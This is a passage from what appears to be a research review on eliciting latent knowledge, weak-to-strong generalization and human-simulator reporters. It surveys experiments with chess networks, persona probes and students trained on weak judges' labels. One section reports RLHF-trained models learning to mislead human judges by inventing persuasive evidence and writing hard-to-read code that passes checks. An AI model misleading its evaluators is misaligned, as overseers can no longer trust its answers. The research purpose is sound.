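Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, isolated the failure more carefully. In 480 scenes, the prompt contained a fact that a character could not have picked up, such as a remark the character could not hear. Zhang paired each scene with a version that differed only in this fact, to account for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used remarks they could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived, but still wrote the character as if it knew more.

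Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, so it is not inevitable. But when Zhang changed both the scene's layout and the character's description, the rate in two of them rose from near zero to 13 and 21 points. Letting models reason first rarely helped, but giving them only what the character could observe worked.

A human simulator similarly has to keep what the predictor knows out of its answers. If it is hard for models to keep their own knowledge out of a simulated person's answers, human simulators may be harder to learn than the worst-case argument assumes. This is modest encouragement at best, because prompts are a weak way to change a model, and fine-tuning made Centaur much better at predicting people's choices than the original Llama was. Zhang's remedy also suggests how a reporter could succeed at simulating a human. It could learn to use only the parts of the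 predictor's activations that describe the footage, which would keep the predictor's other knowledge from leaking into its answers.

### Why base models and assistants may differ

Codex continued buggy code with more bugs, while assistants told to act as children answered almost perfectly. One likely reason is that the two types of model treat the prompt differently.

A base model uses the whole prompt as evidence about who is writing. Codex was close to a base model because its fine-tuning still consisted of predicting code. Kang and colleagues write that post-training aims instead for one consistent voice. They describe the assistant's personality as becoming largely independent of the context, with only things like its current goals still varying.

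An assistant probably treats "answer as a 10-year-old would" as an instruction, which it has to follow using its own idea of a 10-year-old, after training that mostly rewarded correct answers. For a base model, the same sentence would be poor evidence that a child wrote the text, because children hardly ever introduce their work that way. Kang and colleagues argue that a short list of traits fits too many people to identify one, and that samples of a person's own conversation work better. A page of a child's real answers, including mistakes, might be a better prompt for a base model.

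This could also explain part of the null result on expert roles. Zheng and colleagues tested only models fine-tuned to follow instructions, as did Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues. Their results do not measure how much a base model's accuracy depends on the implied author.

The explanation is plausible but has not been properly tested. Kang and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models but did not measure whether the models reproduced a speaker's factual errors. The cues also differed, since Codex was given examples of buggy work while Balog and Bakken's models received only a description of a pupil. To separate the effect of the model from that of the cue, researchers would need to give both cues to the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model. Zhang's results suggest that such a study should also vary the format, since a new layout alone completely changed some models' behavior.

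### When a new prompt brings out the right answer

A role or a set of examples usually contains no facts about the question. If changing the role or examples turns wrong answers into right ones, the information must have been in the model already. For most purposes, this is better evidence of hidden knowledge than a single TruthfulQA score.

The Codex paper uses this idea to define misalignment. It counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, a small amount of fine-tuning or a direct change to the model's internals can get the model to do it, provided the technique brings out an existing ability rather than adding a new one. A model is misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and it is capable both of producing the preferred output and of telling which of the two the user wants. Codex met the first capability condition, since it wrote better code after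 good examples. For the second, the researchers assumed without checking that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognize a request for correct code.

Such evidence can mislead in several ways, most obviously through luck. When Zheng and colleagues picked the best of their 162 roles for each MMLU question, accuracy rose considerably. However, most of their methods for choosing the role in advance did little better than picking one at random. With four options per question, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so finding some role that works proves very little. The improvement has to hold up on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

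A role can also change a model's habits without bringing out any knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a model told to play a skeptic could score higher by saying "no" more often. A role that leads a model to write out more of its reasoning may also help it work out an answer it did not have before. In that case, the model's first reply did not conceal the answer, though the model had the ability to find it.

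Failure to find a better prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either, because the right prompt may be hard to think of. Researchers can easily recognize a successful prompt only when they have an answer key. Suppose the vault's AI says "safe" under one prompt and "stolen" under another. The owner knows that the prompt matters, but not which answer reflects what the predictor has worked out. If the second prompt told the AI to play a suspicious guard, it might say "stolen" every night regardless of what the predictor had worked out.

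## Training experiments in which the writers are known

Nobody knows who wrote most of the text used to train commercial language models, so when a new prompt changes a model's answer, researchers can only guess whose writing it is imitating. Some researchers have instead trained models on text from writers they invented or could identify, such as chess players with public ratings. They can then check whether a model has learned how good each writer is and whether it uses that information.

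### Whether truthfulness carries over to new topics

A model could answer the knuckle question correctly by imitating a rheumatologist, but that would not explain how it could be truthful across unrelated topics. Joshi and colleagues suggest that truthful writers resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share many beliefs and a formal style, so a model may represent them as one persona. Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis is that a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing, represents this in its activations and answers to match. The hypothesis also says that the model can do this only if the truthful writers in its training data have features in common.

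To test the first part, they gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an open model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and had another model grade its answers as true or false. They then trained probes to predict the grade from Alpaca's activations while it was processing the question, before it answered. The best probe reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, of about 65%. Probes did no better than guessing on the instruction that came before the question, and improved as Alpaca processed more of the question.

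Since Alpaca had not yet answered, the probe must have relied on something in the question. Joshi and colleagues think it was probably the style or a false assumption. For instance, someone who asks how long knuckle cracking takes to cause arthritis apparently believes that it does. The topic alone can't explain the result, because the probe beat guessing in five of the six largest categories. But a probe that had only learned which questions Alpaca tends to get wrong would also have succeeded, so the result is consistent with the persona hypothesis but can be explained without it.

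Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 164 questions. As controls, they fine-tuned it on equally many questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. They also tested every version on 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. The table gives the share of truthful answers:

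| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, graded by a model | TruthfulQA, graded by people | BIG-bench, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Truthfulness rose even in whole categories that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. Alpaca must therefore have learned something more general than individual facts, since a model can't infer whether one day's weather reflects the climate from the fact that blood type has no influence on personality. The controls show that the improvement didn't come just from practice at answering questions, and a fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths. These results suggest that fine-tuning brought out a persona the model already had.

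What Alpaca learned may still have been fairly superficial. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up shortcuts such as answering "no." They say that without knowing which features the model uses, it is hard to conclude that it has robustly learned the concept of truth. The BIG-bench results give some reason for this caution, since fine-tuning on true answers raised the score by only about 5 points, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Alpaca started higher on this test, however, so it had less room to improve. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered its score by more than 23 points, so untruthfulness clearly carried over to the new test, while truthfulness may not have.

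*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a rival explanation of how models come to represent truth. It describes a small network, trained on artificial text, that first memorizes facts and then develops an internal signal separating true statements from false ones. The paper contrasts this with the persona account because the signal doesn't depend on particular words that tend to accompany the truth. The difference matters for eliciting latent knowledge because a signal that mostly tracks how truthful people write would be little help in detecting a theft that no truthful person knows about.

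### Reliable and unreliable authors in arithmetic

To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues needed control over the writers. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each training equation began with its writer's name, and each writer had a fixed probability of using the true meaning of each operator. Even the best writers sometimes used the false meaning.

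Seven authors, A to G, wrote equations using four operators. A, B and C used all four, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. The researchers trained a small network on these equations, then had it complete equations that were attributed to D, E, F or G but contained the fourth operator.

In one version, A and B were reliable on every operator and C was unreliable on every operator. The network then gave mostly true answers for G, the most reliable of the newcomers, and mostly false ones for D, the least reliable. In the other version, A, B and C were each reliable on only two operators, with little overlap. The network tended to give false answers for G, because the author whose beliefs most resembled G's was wrong about the fourth operator. Both versions contained true answers for every operator, but the second had no group of consistently truthful authors for the network to recognize.

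When the network was about to answer as D, a probe could still read the true answer from its activations 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. Compared with the Alpaca results, this is better evidence that a model can have the truth available while giving a false answer. But real documents rarely identify their author in the first word, and the true and false meanings in this experiment were about equally hard to compute. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether truth is easier or harder to model than falsehood in ordinary text.

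### Chess players of known strength

Chess games are a good compromise between text by invented authors and text from the open internet. Real people play them, the players have ratings, and a chess program can judge every move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks to predict the text of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks processed the moves one character at a time and were not given the rules of chess.

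A probe on the larger network identified the contents of each board square with 99.6% accuracy. Another probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random weights, so the moves themselves contain some information about the player's skill, but training made that skill much easier to read from the network. Karvonen suspects that the network works out possible moves and the player's skill in parallel, then uses the skill estimate in its last layers to choose a move.

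He tested this by changing the estimate. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and called the difference a skill vector. He then added the vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it, while the network played against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. At that level, Stockfish plays at a rating of about 1300. The table shows the larger network's score over 5,000 games per setting, with a draw counting as half a win:

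| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random openings are much like the buggy code that made Codex write worse programs. Twenty random moves look like terrible play, and the network apparently continued the game as terrible players would. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector more than doubled the network's score without changing the earlier moves, so the network could have played much better than it did.

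This is stronger evidence of imitation than a new prompt can provide, but it has gaps. The probe had to choose between two labels, and a position reached by random moves might look low-skill only because it is so unusual. Strong and weak players also reach different kinds of positions, so the skill vector may contain more than skill. Adding the vector barely helped when games began from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already better than the network. Adding the vector wouldn't help if the network couldn't find a stronger player's moves.

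### Outplaying everyone in the training data

A network that learns only by imitation can outperform everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks trained on games with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, but the network trained with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it.

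Their explanation depends on the temperature, a parameter that controls how a network chooses from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a network cannot outperform the best player. Near a temperature of 0, it almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote.

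Suppose that ten players face the same position. Four choose the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. At a temperature of 1, a network that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move every time, because that is the most common choice. But if the six players all make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common choice, and lowering the temperature to near 0 makes the network play it every time.

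Zhang and colleagues found that the vote helped most in a small number of positions. In games played by the network limited to 1000, a low temperature improved the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different positions.

To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated dataset. This is consistent with stronger players sharing more of their mistakes, but strong players could also agree because they are right. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions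 that a human expert can't.

Much the same happens with facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented facts about fictional people and places and created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts. The experts made their own errors on the rest. GPT-2 trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts at temperature 1.

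*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments on small models trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. When all the incorrect answers followed a single false rule, the smallest model preferred the correct answer in only 47% of pairs, and models of four sizes showed no preference for the truth. With many false rules, the smallest model's figure rose by 43 percentage points, but the correct answers' share of the total probability didn't rise. The incorrect answers' share was split among more answers, so each one was less probable and the correct answer was preferred in more pairs.

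A majority vote therefore can't reliably correct the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and more data from the same kind of people won't help either.

Abreu and colleagues describe another way to beat the experts, which is to listen to the right one. For two experts a and b, they derive the condition

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert answers a question, g is the probability that this expert is the one writing about it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, people must tend to write about what they know. Lawyers probably do write more about contracts than other people, but knuckle cracking may well fail the condition, because laymen have so much to say about it. In a second simulation, each expert was right about just 1% of the facts and mostly wrote about those. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect. Abreu and colleagues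 present this as an answer to shared misconceptions, but the false facts in the simulation still seem to have been random substitutions, so it didn't test a misconception that many experts held.

In the hardest test, no single expert knew the answer. One expert might know who a person's teacher was, and another might know where that teacher was born. A model trained on both experts' writing had to name the teacher's birthplace from a question that mentioned only the pupil. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it could write down the intermediate step, it succeeded more than 60% of the time.

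This raises the limit on what imitation can achieve, since a model can connect facts that no single person has connected. But somebody had written down each of those facts. The SmartVault's predictor might infer a theft from voltages that nobody has described, in which case combining human testimony would not reveal the theft.

### Learning which sources to trust

Besides learning what different writers say, models might learn more from writers who have been right before. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this using invented aliases for famous people. One training document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and answer "queen." Every definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, which represented sources. Definitions with the reliable tag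 always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the unreliable tag always conflicted with them.

In a second stage of training, the model saw new definitions, some with each tag, without questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Its earlier training had changed how much it learned from each source, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

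The model didn't always behave as if it trusted the reliable source. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a new tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. A tag's record of accuracy could also mislead the model. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. The data were also far simpler than what real language models learn from.

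A probe trained to detect which tag had introduced an alias failed in the standard version of the experiment. Training had therefore probably already affected what the model stored or how it retrieved it, rather than leaving the model to look up the source's reliability when it answered. In the sum over authors, by contrast, the model weighs the possible writers as it answers. If a model never properly learned what a distrusted source wrote, implying a different author in the prompt may not bring the information out.

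In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put the name of the website before the text for the first 90% of pre-training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way used 33% less data to match the average test score of one trained without the names.

This also made it possible to test how naming a source affects the model's answers. With no source named, the model answered 54.7% of a set of commonsense questions correctly. It scored 53.6% when the source was 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content, and 60.9% when it was Fact Monster, a trivia site. In a separate comparison, naming suitable websites made almost no difference to a model trained without source names. So a source's name can affect accuracy if the model has learned in training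 what the name implies. The questions tested common sense rather than popular misconceptions, so the lower 4chan score doesn't show that the model was repeating false beliefs from the forum.

The faster training may not come from trust. Gao and colleagues got the same improvement when they replaced each website's name with a random code that showed only which pages belonged together. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may just organize its knowledge better without judging any source's quality, but they don't know which.

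Later work hasn't settled this. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but that scores for a page's quality did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores also speed it up if they are fine-grained enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that source labels helped when a later prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, but hurt when it was too short.

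Researchers in 2026 have mostly tested finished models, by stating in the prompt how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the open model Gemma followed a wrong suggestion 1.3% of the time when the prompt called the source 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it called the source 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source was right 0% of the time. Someone who believed that statement would have moved away from the answer.

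It's also unclear where the models' preferences among sources come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often each source's name appeared in web text alongside the phrase "journalistic standards," and the counts didn't match the models' preferences. However, one phrase is a crude measure of reputation, and the researchers used public collections of web text because they had no access to the models' training data.

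### The missing judge

The chess experiments are the clearest evidence that a network can estimate who is writing, use the estimate and perform below its ability as a result. But the players were trying to win, not acting as judges, and the network's task was to predict their moves. Zhang and colleagues used ratings to choose the training games, but the networks received no ratings or evaluations of the moves. The writers in the arithmetic experiment, the simulated experts and the tagged sources also produced text for a model to predict. None of them was given a question about what another network knew and asked for an answer that a reporter would have to match.

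Alpaca's fine-tuning comes closest because it used labels. However, the true answers came from people who had checked the facts, so matching them meant telling the truth. A truthful model would have matched none of the false answers, so training on those favored untruthfulness.

A 1000-rated chess player could serve as the missing judge by labeling which side is winning in positions simple enough for that player to judge correctly. Researchers could train a reporter on those labels and the activations of a much stronger network, then test it on positions that the player would misjudge. If probes showed that the network had evaluated those positions correctly, the reporter's answers would show whether it had learned to translate the network's evaluation or to simulate a 1000-rated player.

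## Training experiments with labels from a weaker judge

OpenAI ran experiments of roughly this kind in 2023, with small language models in place of the weak chess player. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. A large model that reproduced all of the small model's answers, including the mistakes, would be acting as a human simulator does. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how close each large model came to doing this.

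### How far a student can outperform its judge

The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to serve as the judge. The judge then labeled new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate how well the student could have done. The language models were all base models from the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pre-training the smallest.

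If W is the judge's accuracy, S the student's and C the second copy's, the share of the gap that the student recovers is

(S − W) / (C − W)

A student that always gives the judge's answer recovers 0, and one that does as well as the second copy recovers 1. In the image test, AlexNet was the judge and classified 56.6% of pictures correctly. The larger of two DINO students reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42%.

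On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the judge was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest judges but could recover over 40% when judge and student were close in size. For a given judge, larger students recovered less.

Students did worst at predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Developers use models trained on this task to reward chatbots during reinforcement learning, so Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people. They could not explain why preferences were so much harder than the benchmarks. Training the student first on the conversations without the ratings added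 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered.

### How often students copy mistakes

With unlimited data, fine-tuning on a judge's labels should produce a perfect copy of the judge. Real training stops long before that, but the students agreed with the judge more often than the judge was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. If a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80, at most 70 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so the student has repeated at least 10 of the judge's 30 mistakes.

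Larger students repeated fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller ones did. This may be because the judge was harder for them to copy, or because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that copies the judge's mistake gives the same answer as one that makes the mistake independently. Larger students would therefore agree with the judge's mistakes less often even if they copied just as readily. Comparing each student with its second copy on the questions the judge got wrong would help to separate the two explanations.

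The student copied the judge more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the judge, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Using the judge's labels to decide when to stop did 10 points worse. Standard ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large weights or updating only a small part of the network, didn't help noticeably.

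A more successful method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest judge and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the judge's mistakes, and in a handful of cases their answers matched the truth better than they matched the training labels. In some other cases, such as when the judge and student were close in size, the method helped little or hurt performance.

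Rewarding confidence could backfire in the SmartVault. It reinforces the answers the student is already most confident in, and a reporter might be very confident in predicting what a person watching the footage would say. The benchmark students had little basis for confidently predicting a small language model's answers.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether a probe could read the correct answers from the students' activations. On a subset of the benchmarks, a probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model's activations. After the model had trained on the judge's flawed labels, the same kind of probe was 78% accurate, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though its own answers repeated some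 of the judge's errors. However, the vault's owner wouldn't have correct labels to train such a probe on for the cases that matter.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Two judges with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions. They represented each question as a long list of numbers taken from a language model's activations. The judge was a simple classifier that could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore predict the judge's labels exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the judge.

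They then replaced the judge's mistakes with the same number of random ones. The student could not predict these, and it became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they took a judge that used the first 300 numbers and added random mistakes to its labels. The student's accuracy was close to that of the judge without the added mistakes, so it had filtered out the random mistakes but not the judge's own.

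Human blind spots cause consistent errors, which don't average out as more labels are collected. More labels only make the pattern easier for a model to learn. Experiments that simulate a weak judge by flipping labels at random therefore greatly overestimate how well human supervision works.

In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the judge's opinion into the question, ending each prompt with a sentence such as "I think this is correct" and a request for the student's view. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, though some tasks still improved.

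This is relevant to the argument that pre-training might let a model simulate people with little computation. If a reporter could predict its judge as easily as these students could read the judge's opinion, it would probably learn to repeat that opinion. But the students didn't need to model the judge, because its opinion was stated in their input. A reporter given four minutes of footage would have to work out what a person would conclude from it, which is probably harder than reading a sentence but may be easier than predicting the quirks of a small language model.

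All these experiments use a limited judge and test the student on questions that the judge gets wrong. The second copy and the probe provide some evidence that the student has the relevant knowledge. The experiments fail the fourth condition, because copying the judge's mistakes was the best way to match the labels. It is therefore encouraging that the students departed from the labels as often as they did. Since future models may predict people more easily than these students predicted small models, Burns and colleagues suggest checking the results with human judges, such as third graders supervising the strongest models.

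### Why a student can beat its judge

Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with latent knowledge. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its teacher even when the student is no more capable than the teacher and starts without prior knowledge. Their models are linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of p input values. The teacher learns its weights from a limited number of noisy examples. The student then learns from m new inputs that the teacher has labeled.

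If the number of labels, m, is smaller than the number of weights, p, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the student takes the smallest. This loses part of what the teacher learned. With very few labels, the student loses too much of the useful signal. With as many labels as weights, it reproduces the teacher exactly, including its errors. In between, it may lose more error than signal and become more accurate than the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which values of m allow this, and in some cases those values form two separate ranges.

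In a second version, the student has a larger model than the teacher. Limits on either the number of labels or the size of the student's model can then keep the student from learning the teacher's errors. If the number of labels is the limiting factor, too many labels eliminate the student's advantage. If the size of the student's model is the limiting factor, it has to exceed a certain threshold, and extra labels help.

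Zeinalpour and Najafi also review other explanations. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) showed that stopping training early can help because the student has not yet absorbed all the teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025) showed that a student can compensate for a teacher trained with too little regularization (restraints such as penalties on large weights). Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that among real language models, too many labels from a teacher can eliminate the student's advantage, even when the student is much more capable.

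Less is understood about what happens when the judge and student are similar. Dong and colleagues (2025) relate the error a student inherits from its teacher to the overlap between their internal representations. This fits the science-question experiment, in which the student had all the judge's features and copied its mistakes. It also fits the explanation in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a student improves on its judge where their knowledge differs. If the same misleading evidence leads both to the wrong answer, neither the labels nor the student's own knowledge can correct the error.

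A student that outperforms its judge may not be drawing on latent knowledge. It may only have averaged out the judge's scattered errors, as the chess networks did when they outplayed everyone in their training data. Averaging would not help with tampering that fools the judge every time, so evidence about latent knowledge has to come from cases where the student is right and the judge is consistently wrong.

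### Feedback that rewards convincing answers

People can also supply the ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by reinforcement learning and paid people to check the models' answers from before and after training. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story, which was about 5,000 tokens long. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

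Human ratings were too slow to use directly in training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because their judges mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows what happened to the judges' decisions:

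| What the model was trained on | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' actual accuracy in any of the three cases. The judges didn't seem to be making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones sometimes passed every test a judge had written. When Wen and colleagues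 rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The story results have a serious problem because the model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this by inspecting the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could not check an argument against it. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

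Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences with several changes, including a newer model and a reward model that could both read the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

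Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the training for the other two rows of the table. The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. A tight limit on program length might also have encouraged dense, unreadable code. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues regarded the reward models' limited information as part of the design. The critics accept that rewarding human approval gives a model a reason to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

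The missing text matters even more for the human simulator problem, because a model that has not read the relevant part of the story is bluffing rather than withholding what it knows. The story experiments therefore fail the second condition. The programming experiment is better, but it still doesn't show that the model knew which of its programs were faulty. A probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model did little better than chance on this one.

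Wen and colleagues' models also learned to do something different from a human simulator. A human simulator predicts the conclusion the judge will draw from the evidence and repeats it. These models supplied the evidence, as arguments and programs, and training rewarded them for changing the judge's conclusion. In the SmartVault example, they are closer to the system that searches for actions whose footage people will like than to the reporter. The same training could produce both problems, but finding one is not evidence of the other.

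A simpler experiment is to fine-tune a model directly on people's mistaken answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this can make models imitate human mistakes and perform worse than their base models. A score below the base model's suggests that the model had some ability that its new answers no longer showed. That would be closer to the worst case than anything a benchmark like TruthfulQA can reveal. But the labels contain people's mistakes, so this result also fails the fourth condition.

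### Training on easy cases

Researchers can meet the fourth condition by training the model only on correct labels and then testing it on cases too hard for the judge. The SmartVault's owner does this by labeling only clumsy thefts. Training on easy cases in the hope that the model will do well on hard ones is called easy-to-hard generalization.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical condition under which the easy cases are enough. It describes a system's behavior by the strengths of various features and shows that the ambiguity disappears if the cases people understand vary enough in those features.

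A toy version of the vault illustrates the idea. Let d be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and let c be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the reporter's answer is

a × d + b × c

where a and b are weights it has to learn and a result of 1 means "safe." The direct translator has a = 1 and b = 0, and the human simulator has a = 0 and b = 1. If the camera works in every labeled case, d always equals c, so the labels tell the reporter only that a + b = 1. Both reporters fit, however many cases the owner labels. A single correctly labeled case of a fake diamond on the screen, with d = 0 and c = 1, would force b to be 0 and settle the matter.

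Real reporters are not linear, and although the one extra case would rule out this simulator, it would not rule out a more careful one that fails only on tampering nobody can label. The same paper shows that the ambiguity also disappears if people can use a faithful translation of the AI's thoughts when they judge its behavior, but in the vault example that translation is what we are trying to build.

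Burns and colleagues tested the approach on chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. Models trained only on easy puzzles, in some cases rated no higher than 800, improved on much harder ones, often up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. On language benchmarks, training on harder examples generally gave higher accuracy, but large models often did well after training only on easy ones.

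We can't tell from the failures on hard puzzles whether the models had learned to imitate a weak player. A model might fail because it cannot find the winning move or because it has learned to choose the move a weak player would prefer. The proportion of correct answers is the same in both cases, so we would need to check whether the models chose the same wrong moves as weak players. Many hard questions have this limitation as tests for a human simulator, because the judge doesn't know the answer. In the vault example, the judge has a definite but false belief, so a simulator will make a predictable error.

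Canavan and colleagues came closer to this by adding tempting cues to the questions. They note that methods that learn from easy examples, such as those of Hase and colleagues (2024), have done well on a variety of datasets. But they argue that the usual datasets are too easy, partly because nothing in them stands out more to the model than the truth. In one of their tests, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school math problem from two options, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Other tests added punctuation to a solution or changed its tense.

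Their easy-to-hard method trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied it to the math solutions. They also tested methods that use no labels. All of these did significantly worse on the altered datasets than on ordinary ones. In judging whether political statements were true, most methods made predictions that followed the statements' political leaning instead. Combining methods helped only sometimes.

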